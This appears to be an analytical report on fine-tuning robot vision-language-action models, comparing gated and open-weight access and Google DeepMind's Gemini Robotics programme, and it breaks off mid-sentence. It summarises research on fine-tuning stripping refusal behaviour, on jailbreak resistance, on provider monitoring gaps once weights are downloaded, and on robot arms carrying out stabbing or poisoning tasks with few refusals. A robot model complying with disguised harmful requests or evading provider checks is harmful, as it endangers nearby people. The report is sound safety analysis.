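# Gated Access, Open Weights and Licence Conditions for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Models

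## Robot models, fine-tuning and where a provider can check

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks and often on several kinds of robot, that other organisations adapt to their own robots. Most current examples are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's joint readings, and output motor commands. In this report, the provider is the organisation that trains and releases the model, and the integrator is the firm or laboratory that puts it to work on a particular robot. The integrator usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs.

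Some providers of robot foundation models give access only to selected partners, while others post the weights for anyone to download, sometimes under a licence that forbids certain uses. This choice affects safety because fine-tuning happens after the provider has tested the model and can invalidate the results of those tests. How much the provider can still check at that point depends mostly on who holds the weights.

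### From camera image to motor command

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how one VLA turns a prompt into motor commands. The prompt contains images of the scene, the robot's joint readings and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out a task, such as closing a laptop. A large network in the cloud, derived from Google's Gemini models, processes the prompt in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller decoder on the robot's own computer then produces an action chunk, a short run of successive motor commands. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, which allows only about four chunks a second, but each chunk contains enough commands for the robot to receive 50 a second.

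Chunks can be long. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 steps at a time. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the robot executed 25 of those steps before the model received a new image. At the paper's control rates of 30 to 50 steps a second, the robot moved for half a second or more between images. Limits on force and collisions belong in a conventional low-level safety controller outside the learned model.

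The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) divides the training into stages. A network first learns from images and text. It then learns from robot demonstrations, recorded examples of a robot doing a task, usually with a person steering. Some recent work adds a stage that trains on human preferences. The demonstration stage uses behaviour cloning, which means copying. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, use, the loss on one example is the mean absolute difference between the predicted chunk $\hat{A}$ and the demonstrated chunk $A$:

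$$\ell(\hat{A},A)=\frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\hat{A}_{k,j}-A_{k,j}\right|$$

Here $H$ is the number of commands in a chunk (eight in their experiments) and $d$ is the number of coordinates in each command (seven, with six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper). Training lowers the average of this quantity. No term in it measures whether $A$ was sensible in the circumstances, so any caution the model acquires at this stage has to come from the examples.

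### Why integrators retrain

For example, a firm buys a two-armed robot to pack machined parts into cartons. The robot's grippers differ from those in the provider's laboratory, and its overhead camera hangs lower. An operator steers the arms through 150 packings, and the firm fine-tunes the provider's model on the recordings.

The packing firm probably could not have skipped fine-tuning. Garg and colleagues tried π0.5 on their own ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, without any tuning. The arm went to the correct coloured cube in 80% of trials and to the correct unfamiliar object in 70%, but it grasped none of them. The likely causes were small mismatches in the grippers and the position of the top camera, and the packing firm faces the same mismatches.

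The figure of 150 is realistic too. Google DeepMind got success rates above 70% on seven of eight short tasks from at most 100 demonstrations, which take 15 minutes to an hour to record. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a completely new robot. That model runs on the robot itself and is open only to "trusted testers" whom Google has admitted. Longer and fiddlier work needs more demonstrations. The 2025 Gemini Robotics team used between 2,000 and 5,000 per task for jobs such as folding an origami fox.

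In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) controls three very different robots without further training for each one. All three robots had contributed data to the original training, whereas the packing firm's robot has contributed none, so the result doesn't show that the firm could skip fine-tuning. If one checkpoint could control any robot this way, much of the need for fine-tuning would go away.

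### What 150 successful packings leave out

Each of the firm's recordings starts with an instruction to pack and ends with a full carton. None shows the arms staying still because a colleague's hand is in the box, or stopping halfway because the next item is a battery with a split casing. Robot data is normally like this. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that demonstrations begin with a task instruction and end when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines also delete moments when the robot stands still. When a model is trained to copy these demonstrations, every example therefore pushes it towards continuing to act.

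If the provider's model had learned to stop in some situations, nothing in the 150 recordings would preserve that behaviour as fine-tuning changes the weights. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and it already affects VLA models when they first learn to act. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a vision-language model on robot data often diminishes its reasoning and its understanding of images and text, because robot recordings differ so much from the internet data it was first trained on.

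The caution may also never have reached the motor commands. Vision-language models mostly learn to refuse in words. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, before any extra safety training, refused 78.0% of requests on one harm benchmark when the answer was text, but only 9.7% when the answer was a location in the image. Google DeepMind found a similar gap in 2025. Its models rejected only 20% of pointing requests that invited biased guesses about people, until dedicated training raised the figure to 96%. A motor command is further from text than pointing is. Gemini Robotics does inherit safety training from Gemini, but that training covers conversation. Google DeepMind's published tests of semantic safety (avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what the objects, people and instructions mean) use questions that models answer in words. Scores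 of 82% and upwards on these questions, without adversarial prompts, are weak evidence of what the robot's arms would do.

### The evidence, first in language models and then in robots

The concern that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training comes from research on chatbots. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on harmless instruction data, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share that got the worst grade. One pass through Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction set, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing in up to 1,000 examples of refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites several later studies with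 the same result, and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) presents a training method intended to help language models' guardrails survive later fine-tuning.

Those experiments could measure a loss of refusals because both chatbots refused nearly everything at the outset. The robot studies mostly start from models that had not been trained to refuse, which limits what they can prove.

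The best of these studies on real hardware is *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It pairs tasks that need the same movement and differ only in meaning, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The researchers fine-tuned four VLA models on only the safe task in each pair. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a physical Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin standing in for a baby, the fine-tuned π0 (an earlier Physical Intelligence model) completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of unsafe ones. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of safe demonstrations and refusals, in which the arm approaches and then returns to a resting position, cut unsafe completions to 0.4% without reducing safe completions.

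Chen and colleagues call the first result "hazard amplification", which is a little misleading because their early checkpoints could barely do the dangerous tasks and fine-tuning supplied the missing motor skill. The experiment did not start with a refusal-trained model, so it shows that safety behaviour was absent but cannot measure how much fine-tuning erodes it.

The same limit applies to the study by Jang and colleagues, whose set-up is the closest in scale to the packing firm's. They tested six fine-tuned VLA checkpoints in a simulated kitchen, including a copy of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that they tuned themselves on 200 demonstrations. Given an empty instruction, all six moved the arm in all 200 episodes, and five completed a task nobody had asked for in between 30.5% and 94.0% of episodes. Impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" did not stop the two GR00T checkpoints either.

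Jang and colleagues then repeated the GR00T fine-tuning, but for about 15% of samples they replaced the instruction with a blank or meaningless one and set the target action to holding still. The retrained models no longer completed unrequested tasks on such inputs, but the arm did not reliably hold still. In one training run, it stayed within 5 cm of its starting point in at least 87.5% of episodes on every such input. In another run that differed only in its random seed, the figure fell as low as 1.0%. When the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, all three retrained models moved the arm every time. Two firms could therefore use the same training procedure and data and end up with robots that behave differently, so inspecting the procedure cannot replace testing the result.

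Training a robot model to stop a forbidden task partway is harder than training it not to start. Liu and colleagues let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task in simulation, then handed control to a version trained to suppress it. Some versions that never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning did so in nearly every episode when they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Training the model to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task, alongside its normal work, cut completions after takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops. For integrators, the important result is that harmless demonstrations alone did not teach the model to stop. In a control run that continued training on permitted tasks only, as the packing firm does, the model still completed the forbidden tasks in 99.7% and 100% of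 episodes on the two task sets.

The nearest measurement of what a robot policy actually loses in fine-tuning covers skills rather than safeguards. In simulation, Garg and colleagues trained π0.5 to a 90.8% success rate on ten tasks, and fine-tuning it only on other tasks then cut that rate to 16.6%. On the physical ALOHA robot, training on "pick up" demonstrations restored the grasp but left the robot unable to place anything, and it sometimes took the green cube when told to take the purple one. The training objective, which rewards copying the demonstrations, treats skills and safeguards alike, so a learned stop that is missing from the new data looks as vulnerable as a learned "place".

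This evidence is thin. None of these studies runs the direct experiment, which would take a VLA with a known rate of refusing and stopping, fine-tune it on a hundred or so harmless demonstrations, and measure the rate again. Apart from Chen and colleagues' five task families on one arm, the safety results come from simulation. Even the purpose-built benchmark *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) is simulation-only, and its training data concentrates on safe demonstrations. There is direct evidence that fine-tuned robot policies often lack safety behaviour, but the claim that fine-tuning removes safety behaviour they once had is, for robots, a reasonable inference from chatbots. The distinction need not concern the packing firm, whose robot fails to stop either way. It matters to a provider because comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal a loss of safety behaviour only if the original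 model had that behaviour.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for arrangements in which a developer lets people use a model without handing it over. The developer controls how users interact with the system, through technical and often bureaucratic means. The aims are to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. The first aim requires use controls, which can be built into the software or into a procedure such as vetting applicants. The second requires controls on modification and reproduction, because otherwise somebody could retrain the model to remove the use controls.

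A developer can let others use a model without giving them its weights, and users can still have the model fine-tuned. Shevlane describes modification "at arm's length", where the developer vets a proposed change and the user never holds the weights. Under this scheme, the packing firm would upload its 150 recordings and then get access to a retrained model.

This scheme is harder to apply to robots, however. Shevlane thinks structured access suits cloud services best and calls it an uphill struggle for locally run software, but concedes that some machines, such as autonomous vehicles, cannot rely on a connection. Many factory robots are in the same position. A provider can put technical locks on local copies, for example by encrypting the weights with a secret key or engineering them so that any alteration ruins the model's performance. But several of these locks work by preventing fine-tuning,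 which makes them a poor fit for a product that integrators want for fine-tuning.

Releases run roughly from closed to open. At the closed end, the provider keeps the model for itself. Next come hosted models that outsiders can only query, then hosted models that they can also fine-tune through the provider, then local copies for admitted users. Open weights follow, first with licence conditions and then under permissive licences that allow almost anything. At the open end, the provider also publishes the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model from scratch. Structured access clearly includes the hosted models and less clearly includes the gated local copies. It excludes open weights, whatever their licence. Shevlane leaves licences out of the analysis, except to note that developers could use them alongside technical controls.

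### Six places to act

Between the packing firm's first enquiry and the robot's first shift, the provider has six places at which it could step in.

1. Admission of the user. The provider can ask who the firm is and what the robot will do before granting access. This works once. After a download the provider cannot take the file back, and, as Shevlane notes, recipients can pass it on to people who never applied.

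2. The training data. A provider that receives the 150 recordings can screen them or add examples of stopping. Once the firm has the weights it trains on its own computers and the provider sees none of the data. It can still publish a set of refusal demonstrations and recommend them, which is advice and no longer a check.

3. The training job. A provider that runs the job chooses the settings, and these matter: Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. After a download the firm chooses. The provider's remaining influence lies in the default training script, which could mix in safety examples automatically until somebody deletes the line.

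4. The finished checkpoint. The provider can test the retrained model and refuse to release it if it fails. The seed-to-seed differences that Jang and colleagues found make this the hardest check to replace. With downloaded weights it survives only if the firm runs the provider's tests itself or sends the checkpoint back, and no technical barrier compels it to do either.

5. The running robot. Where part of the model stays on the provider's servers, as the large network in the original Gemini Robotics did, the provider can monitor use and cut off access. A fully local copy ends that, unless the firm agrees to share logs or keeps some hosted component in the loop. The robot's low-level safety controller goes on working, but it is in the integrator's hands.

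6. The contract. Its terms still bind the firm after a download, and they can forbid uses, require tests or oblige the firm to report accidents. Qi and colleagues suggest licences under which a fine-tuned version must pass checks defined by the model's creator before anyone releases it. They also concede that monitoring and enforcement are difficult, and a provider that has lost sight of the data, the training and the robot will usually learn of a breach from somebody else.

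A gated model that has to run on the robot is a difficult case. The provider has vetted the integrator, but some form of the weights is on the integrator's premises. Whether the provider can still check the data, training and checkpoint depends on where the fine-tuning takes place. Google's programme for Gemini Robotics On-Device is the leading example.

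## Google DeepMind's gated fine-tuning of Gemini Robotics On-Device

Gemini Robotics On-Device is a VLA small enough to run entirely on the robot's own computer. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, announced it on 24 June 2025 in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (2025). The model was the company's first VLA that outside developers could fine-tune, but they first had to apply to a trusted tester programme. Google gives those it admits the model and a way to fine-tune it.

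### Access since June 2025

Parada said Google was "initially" releasing the model to a select group to learn more about its use and safety and to gather feedback. On-Device 2 followed thirteen months later, on 30 July 2026, and Google DeepMind again distributed it only to trusted testers. Firms can join a waitlist through Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* product page, which gives no criteria for admission.

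The company has used several names for this arrangement, but under each one Google decides who gets the model. The product page for the first version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device*, called it a "private preview", while Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, referred to "early-access partners".

Over the same period, Google widened access to its embodied reasoning (ER) models, which plan a robot's work and leave the movements to a VLA. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made one of these models available to developers generally but limited the VLA released alongside it to select partners. It did the same with their successors in July 2026.

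Control over the weights explains part of this pattern, since a hosted reasoning model stays on Google's servers and an on-device VLA does not. But Google also restricted the larger VLAs, even though the original Gemini Robotics kept its main network in the cloud. The restricted models all produce motor commands. Google may also limit access for a practical reason, since getting a new robot working with a partner takes engineers' time.

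The latest release is Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new version of the main VLA, introduced on 10 November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Manufacturers are already trying it. In proof-of-concept tests at Mercedes-Benz, it packed automotive parts with a 96% success rate, although success across Google's evaluations ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the task (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). It is unclear whether this release widened access to any of the VLAs. Google DeepMind lists On-Device 2 on its product page as a model for trusted testers.

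### How well the model adapts

Parada said in 2025 that the first version could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Google had tested it on seven dexterous tasks, including zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, with fewer than 100 examples. The model's average success rate was about 68%, compared with about 53% for the best earlier on-device model and 80% for the larger Gemini Robotics.

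Moving to an unfamiliar robot is harder than learning a new task on a familiar one. Google had trained the first version only for ALOHA robots. Parada described further adapting it to a pair of Franka arms, which folded a dress and assembled an industrial belt, and to Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Parada's post did not give success rates or the number of demonstrations needed for either robot.

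The model card for On-Device 2, a short document describing the model and its limits, reports success rates on new robots. Google DeepMind compared the two versions on the SO101, an inexpensive open-source arm, and on a robot from the company Dexmate. Neither robot was used in the model's training before the adaptation stage. The engineers measured success as they increased the number of hours per task.

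| Robot | Version | Success at fewest hours | Success at most hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The hours probably refer to recorded demonstrations, since the comparison appears in the card as a "data scaling evaluation". Parada says the whole adaptation to a new two-armed robot, which uses fewer than 200 examples, takes a few hours. The lower figure in each row comes from the smallest amount of data on the graph, so it may not be the model's score before fine-tuning.

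Google DeepMind does not give the number of trials, but every SO101 figure is a multiple of 1/15 and every Dexmate figure is a multiple of 1/45, so each point may be based on as few as 15 trials for SO101 and 45 for Dexmate. With 15 trials, a measured success rate of 53.3% would be compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 75%. The improvement over the first version would still be hard to attribute to chance, because the first version would have succeeded once in 15 attempts and the new one eight times.

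The second version probably improved because Google designed it from the start to control several kinds of robot. It also uses motion transfer, a technique from Gemini Robotics 1.5 that helps skills learned on one robot carry over to another.

These results make the programme worth applying to for the packing firm, but one round of fine-tuning will probably not be enough. A robot that fails a quarter of its attempts is not ready to work unattended, so the firm would record more packings and train again, perhaps several times. Each round produces a different checkpoint, which safety tests of the previous one do not cover. The published figures also do not separate kinds of failure, so an arm that stops short of the carton would count the same as one that hits the operator.

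### From upload to download

Testers fine-tune the model with a software kit whose documentation is public. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the kit's code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not cover the model. Google DeepMind warns in the *Safari SDK* documentation that most functions work only for trusted testers and that the kit is not an officially supported Google product.

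The documented steps would take the packing firm from its recordings to a working model roughly as follows.

1. The firm records its 150 packings, for which the kit includes a library for logging robot data.

2. It runs the command `upload_data`, which sends the recordings to what the documentation calls a "data ingestion service". A second command, `data_stats`, then shows how much data is available for training.

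3. It requests a training job with `train`. The required settings are a task identifier, a start date and an end date, so the firm picks its training data by task and period. If the operator demonstrated badly on the Monday, the firm can leave Monday out.

4. It runs `serve` with the number of the finished job, which makes the retrained model available to run. The kit also contains tools for evaluating a model in simulation and on a real robot.

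5. It runs `download` to fetch the fine-tuned checkpoint.

The commands imply that training takes place on Google's computers, although the documentation does not state this outright. The user uploads data, requests a job and downloads the result, and there is no command for training locally. The workflow therefore resembles Shevlane's modification at arm's length, except that the user downloads a copy of the weights at the end.

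Until that last step, Google can act on the training data, the training job and the finished checkpoint. For example, it could add demonstrations of a robot holding still to every job without asking the firm to do anything, or withhold the download if the checkpoint failed a test.

The public documents described here (the software documentation, the two model cards and the launch posts) do not mention Google screening testers' recordings or testing the retrained model for safety. Both model cards mention "safety filtering", but only of the data Google used to train the original model. Google may still run such checks, for instance under terms that it shows only to testers. The documented workflow gives Google the opportunity to do so but is not evidence that it does.

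A proper test would also take some work, because Google does not have the packing firm's robot. Google could run the retrained model on recorded images of a hand in the carton and check whether the predicted commands keep the arms still. That would catch a model that does not respond to the hand at all. Testing what happens when the hand appears halfway through a movement would require access to the firm's workstation or a simulation of it.

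### Once the checkpoint is on the robot

The first version runs without a data network, which Parada presented as an advantage for sites with poor connections and tasks that cannot tolerate delay. It also means Google cannot see what the robot does, because the camera images and motor commands stay on the premises of the firm using it. The documentation describes no reporting of logs to Google, no expiry date and no way to switch off a downloaded model remotely.

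The `serve` command may be an exception. The documentation does not specify where a serving job runs. If it runs on Google's servers, Google could in principle observe what the model receives and stop the job. A firm that relied on it would then lose the network independence it wanted from an on-device model, so it would presumably download the checkpoint before deploying the robot.

Updates also become harder. If Google improves how the original model reacts to people nearby, the packing firm's checkpoint does not get the improvement because it is based on the older version. Someone has to fine-tune the new version on the firm's recordings and test the result. If Google has kept the uploaded recordings, this should be easier under its arrangement than with weights the firm trained itself, because the firm could request another job, though it would still have to decide to do so.

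The form in which Google supplies the downloaded checkpoint determines whether a tester could retrain it again without Google seeing. The documentation does not specify the form or mention any of the technical locks that Shevlane discusses. If the file contains ordinary, readable weights, a capable engineering team could continue training with its own code and produce a model that Google had never held. The only deterrents would then be the agreement with Google and the prospect of losing access to future versions.

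### Which tests Google reports

The two model cards differ most in their sections on safety. The first, Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), lists three areas of risk: error, including misunderstood instructions; discriminatory behaviour; and misuse, particularly through jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety behaviour. The card includes results on how well the model generalises and follows instructions, but none from safety tests.

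In the second card, Google DeepMind says that it did carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour). It tracked collision rates, motion quality and how well the model performed in conditions unlike its training data. These tests were "for specific physical embodiments" (particular robots), but the card doesn't identify the robots or include any results.

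Even full results would be of limited use to the packing firm. How often an arm collides with something depends on its reach, what its cameras can see and what is around it. The firm has changed all three, and fine-tuning has also changed the commands. The results would be more useful to Google, which could repeat the tests on a retrained model to check for deterioration, but only if it had a robot or simulation that the model could run on.

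According to the second card, Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so the evaluation does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control. The model has difficulty with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots with many joints. If the packing firm later mounted its arms on a wheeled base, it could no longer rely on Google's evaluation. The documented training command does not require users to specify the robot's type of base.

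Google DeepMind writes in the card that On-Device inherently minimises the usual risks of generated content because it outputs only physical actions. That is true of abusive text, but the argument deserves some scepticism because the model also cannot refuse in words. It can decline the battery with the split casing only by moving the arms somewhere harmless or keeping them still, and the card contains no measurement of how often it does either.

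### What developers must add

Both cards recommend placing an embodied reasoning model above the VLA to check whether an instruction is safe in the circumstances, and a low-level safety controller below the VLA. The 2026 card adds balance control and hardware-specific safety mechanisms, which could include an emergency stop. The cards recommend these safeguards to the developer, but the VLA that the packing firm downloads includes none of them.

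Parada explained the reasoning behind this arrangement to the technology site Ars Technica in June 2025. In Google's set-up, a reasoning model passes instructions to the VLA, which calls a low-level controller that typically limits the arm's speed and force. According to the article, *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, the on-device release contains only the VLA. The reporter wrote that developers would be "on their own" in building the rest, although Google suggested that they copy its set-up by connecting the robot to the Live API, a hosted Gemini service with a safety layer.

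Testers now get more help with this than they did at first. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's documentation covers only data, training, serving and download. A later version adds a framework for building robot agents on the Live API, with a worked example for ALOHA. The packing firm would have to write the connection to its own robot, but it could build on the framework and the example.

In the June 2025 announcement, Parada also recommended that developers test the complete system on Google's semantic safety benchmark and red-team it at every level. On-Device cannot answer the benchmark's questions in words, so the answers would have to come from the hosted reasoning model, which the packing firm has not altered. A good score would therefore reveal little about On-Device, the one component that fine-tuning changed. Red-teaming the physical robot would be more informative, but the firm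 would have to organise that itself.

The low-level controller works offline, but the Live API needs an internet connection. A firm that chose On-Device because its factory has no reliable network would therefore lose the recommended semantic safety layer whenever the connection failed, unless it found a reasoning model it could run on site.

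## A hosted reasoning model above a fine-tuned local policy

Google recommends having an ER model on its servers break the job into steps, hand each step to the packing firm's fine-tuned VLA and follow the result on video. The version released in July 2026, Gemini Robotics ER 2, builds on a general-purpose Gemini model. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists only hosted access through an API.

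The arrangement suits a provider because fine-tuning the VLA doesn't change the ER model. Any caution Google trained into ER 2 and tested remains after the firm trains its own VLA on 150 packings. Google can also monitor use, cut off access and quickly replace ER 2 with a better model. How much safety this adds depends on what the ER model can see and what happens to the arms when it refuses.

### How the upper model controls the robot

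ER 2 outputs text, so it cannot move a motor directly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the robot's lower-level controls as "tools", which the model uses by writing requests. One tool might start the VLA with an instruction, and another might halt the arms. The Live API maintains a two-way connection, so ER 2 keeps receiving video and sound while the robot works and can plan the next step during the current one. ER 2 works with any VLA, including one that a firm has fine-tuned from downloaded weights.

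The firm's own software sits between the request and the arm. Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide* makes this software responsible for authorising, validating, logging and sequencing the calls that ER 2 proposes. The integrator therefore writes the code that puts the Google model's decisions into effect. If the packing firm never declares a stop tool, ER 2 cannot stop the arms, even if the video clearly shows a hand in the carton.

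The firm should connect the stop tool to the robot's controller, which can halt the motors whatever the VLA outputs. Sending the VLA a new instruction such as "hold still" is easier, but the stop then depends on the model that fine-tuning has changed. All six fine-tuned VLAs that Jang and colleagues tested moved the arm in every episode even when the instruction was blank.

### An order to pack a damaged battery

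Suppose the operator says "pack everything in the tray", and one of the items is a battery with a split casing. ER 2 receives the instruction and the camera view, then draws up a plan. It might detect the split casing, leave the battery out and prompt the operator for instructions. Google DeepMind has included this kind of explicit reasoning about safety violations in its robot agents since Gemini Robotics 1.5.

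If ER 2 doesn't detect the damage, the layers below it probably won't either. The VLA has learned from 150 recordings in which the right action was always to pack the next item. The low-level safety controller limits force and speed, and a split battery is unlikely to trigger those limits because it weighs the same as a sound one.

If the firm divides the job into small steps, ER 2 gets more chances to detect a problem. With a single tool called `fill_carton`, ER 2 approves the job once and the VLA then picks up a dozen items unsupervised. With a tool that packs one named item, ER 2 makes a new decision before each item. Smaller steps take longer, and they help only if the VLA follows the instruction. Garg and colleagues' fine-tuned robot sometimes took the green cube when told to take the purple one. Similarly, ER 2 could correctly tell the arm to pack a bracket, and the arm could pick up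 the battery instead.

ER 2 might still catch that mistake on video. Google designed it to detect failures such as slips and spills from a continuous feed, whereas the previous version worked from still images. However, it judges a task's progress only roughly. When Hansen and Xu had it sort video frames into five stages, from just begun to nearly done, it chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, which was better than competing models. A battery in the gripper is probably easier to recognise than a stage of progress, and the arm takes a few seconds to carry it to the carton, which is long enough for a hosted model to intervene.

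Other failures happen too quickly to catch, or leave no visible trace. The gripper might squeeze the battery hard enough to widen the split, or the robot's elbow might knock a colleague's arm while it packs the carton correctly. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) allows for such cases by building risk triggers into its simulated robot-arm tasks, which record unsafe behaviour even when the robot nominally completes the job. An ER model that judges each step by whether the item reached the carton would count the same episode as a success.

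### A person walks into the work area

Now suppose that a colleague walks towards the arms while the VLA is placing a part. The firm's software sends the camera image to Google, ER 2 recognises a person who is too close, and it calls the stop tool. The call travels back over the network, the software passes it to the controller, and the arms brake. Meanwhile the colleague keeps walking. At speed $v$, the distance they cover before the arms are still is

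$$d=v\,(t_{\text{send}}+t_{\text{model}}+t_{\text{return}}+t_{\text{brake}})$$

An ordinary walking pace is about 1.4 metres a second. If the network takes 0.1 seconds each way, the model 0.8 and the brakes 0.3 (figures chosen only for illustration), the colleague covers 1.8 metres before the arms stop. ER 2 would have to send the stop command while they were still nearly two metres outside the arms' reach. It could do that for somebody crossing an open floor, but not for somebody already at the bench who puts a hand in the carton, which takes perhaps half a second.

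Google's published results do not include this delay. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work on its own once the area was clear, and that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on a human-proximity benchmark. They do not state how many times they tested this, how close the person came or how long the robot took to stop.

The nearest available figure comes from a different task, finding the moment in a video when something critical happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2's answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. This is an error in locating an event, not a reaction time, but a person can walk 1.3 metres in that time. Hansen and Xu present the result as the sub-second performance that robots need to operate safely, which seems far too generous for an arm within reach of people.

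The automatic restart is also risky. If the colleague crouches behind a stack of cartons, the area may look clear on camera, and ER 2 could restart the arms while the colleague is still beside them.

Parada describes stopping when someone comes too close as a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. Those standards also specify how dependable the stop must be, and a model can stop correctly in a demonstration without meeting them. Google does not claim that its models meet them. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a safety page covering the earlier 1.5 models, Google DeepMind says the models are designed to stop work when they detect people entering the area, but that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

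The same page compares Google's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but are hard to get through when stacked. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the packing firm feeds the VLA and ER 2 from the same overhead camera, a carton lid that blocks the camera's view of the colleague's hand hides it from both models.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Most of Google's evidence about such models' judgment comes from the ASIMOV family of tests. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built the original test, which covers 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also generated "constitutions", written rules for a robot's behaviour, and their highest alignment rate was 84.3%.

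Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, harder to answer from text alone. They turned accounts of real injuries and operating limits for robots into photorealistic images and videos, including scenes in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. One part tests whether a model recognises risks and how severe an injury could be. Another tests whether it respects the limits of a particular robot, such as its maximum force or reach. The last part uses video to test whether it perceives danger as it develops. In an example answer on Google's safety page, the model watches a child near an electrical outlet and puts the last possible moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds.

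According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every major model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. For the packing firm, this would be like telling the planner that the gripper must not lift more than two kilograms and finding heavier parts in at least three plans out of ten.

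All three models date from 2025, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ER 2. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about constraints in their instructions, and these models achieved the best results so far on constraint satisfaction. Google reports that ER 2 is significantly better at following safety instructions, and the same approach may explain part of the gain.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with ER 2, is closer to the packing firm's set-up because it tests a model directing a VLA. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu also list monitoring the surroundings. Neither launch post gives a score, and both refer readers to a separate safety technical report for details. According to gmagazine, the dataset is public under a licence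 that allows reuse, so the packing firm could use it to test ER 2 with its own prompt and tool descriptions.

Even a perfect score would leave the firm with work to do, because the benchmark counts a refused tool call as a success whether or not the arms in a real factory would have stopped. *ARC* makes the broader objection that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, since testing a model does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Stressing this gap helps promote the paper's own certification scheme, but the gap is real, because the benchmark does not test the fine-tuned VLA, the stop tool or the workstation.

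### Refusals under pressure

An operator can disguise a dangerous request to a robot. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test that presents unsafe requests as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the company reported 82% jailbreak resistance for ER 2 and 99.5% for another model, Gemini 4 Argon. The company did not say that the 99.5% came from ASIMOV-Jailbreak.

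At 82%, roughly one disguised request in six would get past ER 2. That is a high failure rate for a safeguard, although few packing operators are trying to trick the robot. The comparison also shows the advantage of keeping the upper model on a server. If Google put a model as resistant as Argon behind the same interface, the packing firm would benefit without recording new demonstrations.

Tests of other companies' models on physical arms give little reason to rely on refusals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers gave control of two-armed robots to two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and to a VLA called MolmoAct2. In 300 trials covering five hazardous tasks, the researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals. Twenty came from one model refusing one task, and the other 280 trials produced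 two.

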